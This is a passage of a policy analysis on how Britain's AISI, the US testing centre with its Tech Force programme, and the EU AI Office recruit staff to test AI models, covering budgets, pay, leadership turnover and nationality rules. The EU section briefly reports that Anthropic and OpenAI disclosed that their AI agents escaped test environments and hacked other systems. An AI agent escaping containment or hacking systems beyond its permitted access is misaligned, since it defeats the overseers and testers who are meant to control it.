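Demand for AI specialists fell as well. Agencies posted 318 technical jobs that specified AI skills in 2024, or about 26 a month. Between the start of 2025 and Brookings' report in April 2026, they posted 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, or about ten a month. The two counts may be based on slightly different definitions, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

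### Tech Force

In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year government jobs. The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, reported likely pay of $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

OPM assesses applicants once and puts the good ones on a shared list from which any participating agency can hire, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). This saves agencies from separately testing the same engineer. But each agency still has to choose people and make its own offers, so hiring can remain slow at some agencies.

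OPM's director, Scott Kupor, recommends shared adverts and technology recruiting programmes, both of which the Biden administration had already used (Newhouse, 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*).

Progress was very slow at first and then much faster:

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Agencies get the first lists of candidates; OPM's original deadline for the first cohort to start |
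| May 2026 | 10 people have started work |
| Late May 2026 | About 200 people hired, though many have yet to start |
| Mid-November 2026 | About 500 engineers have started |

The March lists covered software and data engineers, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). The two counts from May come from Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) and FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). The counts may differ because an engineer who has accepted a federal job can wait weeks to start it.

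By November, Kupor thought the programme was "going really well", although FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) noted that it had reached only half its initial goal. Both descriptions are fair, since Tech Force was more than seven months late but had added nearly 500 people in about six months. At that pace, it would reach 1,000 in the spring of 2027. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM also plans versions for particular departments.

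Tech Force will probably do less for AI testing than its size suggests. Software engineers can build the tools that run a test, but deciding what to test and whether a model has passed takes senior judgement. AI safety employers already struggle to find people with that judgement, and most Tech Force recruits are near the start of their careers. FedScoop reported in May that the programme expected its first manager from industry to start soon.

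Tech Force also makes little attempt to keep people. Nextgov/FCW contrasts it with the US Digital Corps, an earlier scheme meant to lead to permanent federal jobs. Tech Force's private partners have promised to consider its alumni for jobs, and can nominate their own employees for temporary government posts. This makes a two-year post less of a career risk, which should attract better applicants. It also means that an engineer may spend those two years working on matters that affect a likely future employer.

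Brookings welcomes temporary hiring but argues that it can't replace permanent staff, partly because officials who dislike a new idea can wait for the visiting technologist to leave. The hiring numbers also look better than they are, because a programme that hires 1,000 people a year for two years each levels off at 2,000 staff if everyone leaves on schedule. After that, it needs 1,000 recruits a year just to stay the same size.

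### The testing centre in 2026

The Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, dropping the word "safety" from the name. NIST (2025) described its new role as the industry's main point of contact in government. A list of its priorities from NIST (2026) also left out the word "safety". The list included helping AI spread through the American economy, tracking competition with China and making American AI secure.

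The centre nevertheless continued testing models. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that it worked informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their models could help with hacking or with biological or nuclear weapons. By the summer of 2026, the White House was relying on the centre to judge which new models showed a real increase in dangerous abilities.

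CAISI gets $10 million a year for this, about an eighth of AISI's budget, ABC News reports. If a technical employee costs about $250,000 a year including benefits, the entire budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing, travel or outside experts. Half the budget would pay for about 20, compared with over 100 at AISI. CAISI may be able to borrow staff and equipment from elsewhere in NIST, but NIST has fewer people to lend than it used to. OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

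CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the post within days in April 2026, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also run the centre in the meantime.

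The official's account is plausible, since Raman had apparently been reviewing candidates for several weeks before Fall left. But whatever the reason for Fall's departure, the department still hadn't found a permanent director for the centre by 8 November, 16 weeks later.

Sometime before August, the centre suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, to match the administration's preferred term for AI. The White House also asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press.

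Critics worry about the centre's independence, since the White House could soften or suppress findings it dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that nonpartisan technical experts should serve the public in this role.

Others expect the centre to gain influence. A small team several layers down in the Commerce Department can find a serious danger without any senior official reading about it. The same team reporting to the White House might get a decision within days, and perhaps a bigger budget. AISI benefited from this kind of access because its first chair reported directly to the prime minister.

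Both readings can be true, because a government body can gain influence while losing independence. AISI kept publishing while it was close to ministers, so outsiders could see some of its work. The American centre, however, had stopped publishing months before the reporting arrangement came to light. The arrangement therefore may not have caused the centre to stop publishing, but it makes the lack of publications matter more. The optimists will have a much stronger case if the centre starts publishing unwelcome results again.

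The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership, but it didn't explain why the reports stopped. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a new task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

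All of this presumably makes hiring harder. A researcher considering a job at the centre can't know who will run it, whether they will be able to publish, or whether a past employer will count against them. Burns's case is particularly likely to discourage people who have worked for a frontier company.

### What happened to former chief AI officers

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at the careers of 27 people who had been in charge of AI at a federal agency. It found that the job mostly reinforced the career they already had and seldom sent them in a new direction. The finding bears on whether the government could also lose experts because working there makes them more attractive to industry.

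This is mildly reassuring about the revolving door, but it is also expected, because someone who has managed government computer systems for 20 years will probably stay in that line of work. Many chief AI officers held the title alongside another senior job. FedScoop reported in 2025 that they included the Commerce Department's chief information officer, the Agriculture Department's chief data officer and the chief technology officer at Veterans Affairs.

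The study also covers only 27 people. If they were a random sample of everyone who has left the job, and half of them had moved to private companies, the true share could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. If none of them had joined a frontier AI company, the true share could still be as high as 10%. Sampling error matters less if the 27 are most of the people who have ever left.

Applying the result to other staff is harder. Chief AI officers decide how agencies use AI, and few of them run safety tests. A 28-year-old engineer who has spent two years testing unreleased models has skills that a frontier company badly wants, and might well double their pay by leaving. Researchers would have to track testers' careers to learn whether government testing jobs redirect them.

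### New competition from auditors

In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary safety pact with Trump, who wanted "tremendous self-policing". The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

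Four weeks is far too short to train anyone, so if the auditors are to examine the models themselves, they will need people who can already do so. Most of those people work for AI companies, nonprofits such as METR, or government testing centres. If each of the six companies' auditors needs ten experienced testers, the total is 60 people, more than CAISSI could employ on its whole budget. An audit firm paid by an AI company can also offer far higher salaries than a government.

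The competition may be milder in practice. An auditor could just check whether a company follows its own procedures, which mostly takes people who know about security and compliance. Such limited audits are more likely at first, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. One firm might also audit several companies.

Auditors could help the government if it can see their findings, because a small government testing centre could then concentrate on the most worrying results. But the centre would still need enough experts to notice a bad audit. If its best testers left to work for the auditors, the government would find it harder to tell whether the pact was working.

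### The EU AI Office

In Brussels, the EU AI Office's staff have to enforce the law on general-purpose AI models for the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to TNW's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

The EU AI Office's powers may soon get a serious test. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The office would need people who can read an agent's activity records, work out how it escaped and judge whether the company should have foreseen it. It would also need good lawyers, since some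 argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it said the office would have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants. Only one of the original five units dealt with AI safety, and the office also promotes AI research and helps European companies adopt the technology. Its total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people could test a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and comparing it with AISI's staff of about 200 makes the EU look stronger than it is.

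The office hires many of its technology specialists as contract staff, and the EU's general employment rules make these jobs less attractive. The Commission can generally employ someone on this type of contract for no more than six years. That is longer than Tech Force's two years and long enough to complete an investigation, but anyone who wants to stay longer has to win a different kind of post.

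The EU pays staff on a fixed scale, with no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. In 2024, the lowest grade for graduate contract staff paid roughly €4,000 a month, and experienced people started higher. AISI's lowest advertised technical salary is £65,000, or about £5,400 a month. The gap in take-home pay is smaller, because EU staff pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, and most who move to Belgium for the job get an extra 16%. Neither the British nor the European salary comes close to what a frontier company would offer a senior researcher.

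The nationality requirement probably excludes more good candidates than any other rule. Contract staff normally have to be citizens of an EU country and know two official EU languages, whereas AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Many of the largest AI safety fellowships are in London and Berkeley, and most of their British, American and Indian graduates can't work at the AI Office. An exception for a few dozen technical posts would have little downside, though some member states might object to foreigners seeing confidential information from investigations.

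Senior recruitment has been slow as well. The AI Office structure that the Commission announced in May 2024 included a lead scientific adviser, but the Commission was still inviting applications for the post late that year. AISI, which is only about a year older than the AI Office, had tested 16 models by then.

The office can fill some of its gaps with its scientific panel and outside contractors. These work better for a planned evaluation than for a sudden investigation, which needs people who already know the case and can work on it every day.

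### Comparing the three

| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI and Tech Force | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £66m a year | $10m a year for CAISSI | Part of the Commission's budget; about €9m of contracts advertised in 2025 |
| Hiring speed | More than 30 technical researchers in about a year, over 100 in three | Tech Force: 500 engineers across government in under a year | Plan for over 140 staff of all kinds; slow for the top scientific post |
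| Pay | £65,000–£145,000 | Tech Force: about $150,000–$200,000 | From roughly €4,000 a month in 2024, with low tax |
| Stability | Three directors in about a year, no gap in leadership | Two directors gone in 2026, no permanent successor by November | Contracts of up to six years |

Pay doesn't explain why Britain has built the larger testing team. AISI's salaries run from about $82,000 to $184,000 at early 2025 exchange rates, and Tech Force offers more at both ends. Special hiring powers can't be the whole explanation either, because American agencies had them from late 2023 and still made only some of their planned hires. Legal authority doesn't seem to help much with recruitment either. AISI can't demand access to a model, while the AI Office has plenty of power but has had to hire under much more restrictive rules.

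Funding is a more plausible explanation. The American centre had an eighth of AISI's budget, so it couldn't have built a team of the same size even if every candidate had accepted. Nationality rules are another plausible cause, at least of the gap between London and Brussels, because they shrink the pool of people eligible to work for the Commission.

The clearest evidence on the effect of stability comes from the United States, where the rate at which agencies advertised AI jobs fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025, while pay scales and citizenship rules stayed much the same. The freeze and the cuts are a far more likely reason than rising salaries at AI companies, which might have put applicants off but don't explain why the government advertised fewer jobs. Changes of director seem to matter less than changes of policy, because AISI also had three directors in about a year and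 kept recruiting.

Three governments are too few to separate the causes of their results. Britain's money, flexible pay, hiring exceptions and support from the prime minister all arrived within about a year of each other, so nobody can tell how well any one of them would have worked alone. In the United States, the repeal, the firings, the hiring freeze and the centre's new purpose came just as close together. Britain was also hiring in 2023, before AI companies had bid salaries up to their present level, so a government that copied its methods exactly in 2027 might get fewer people for the same money.
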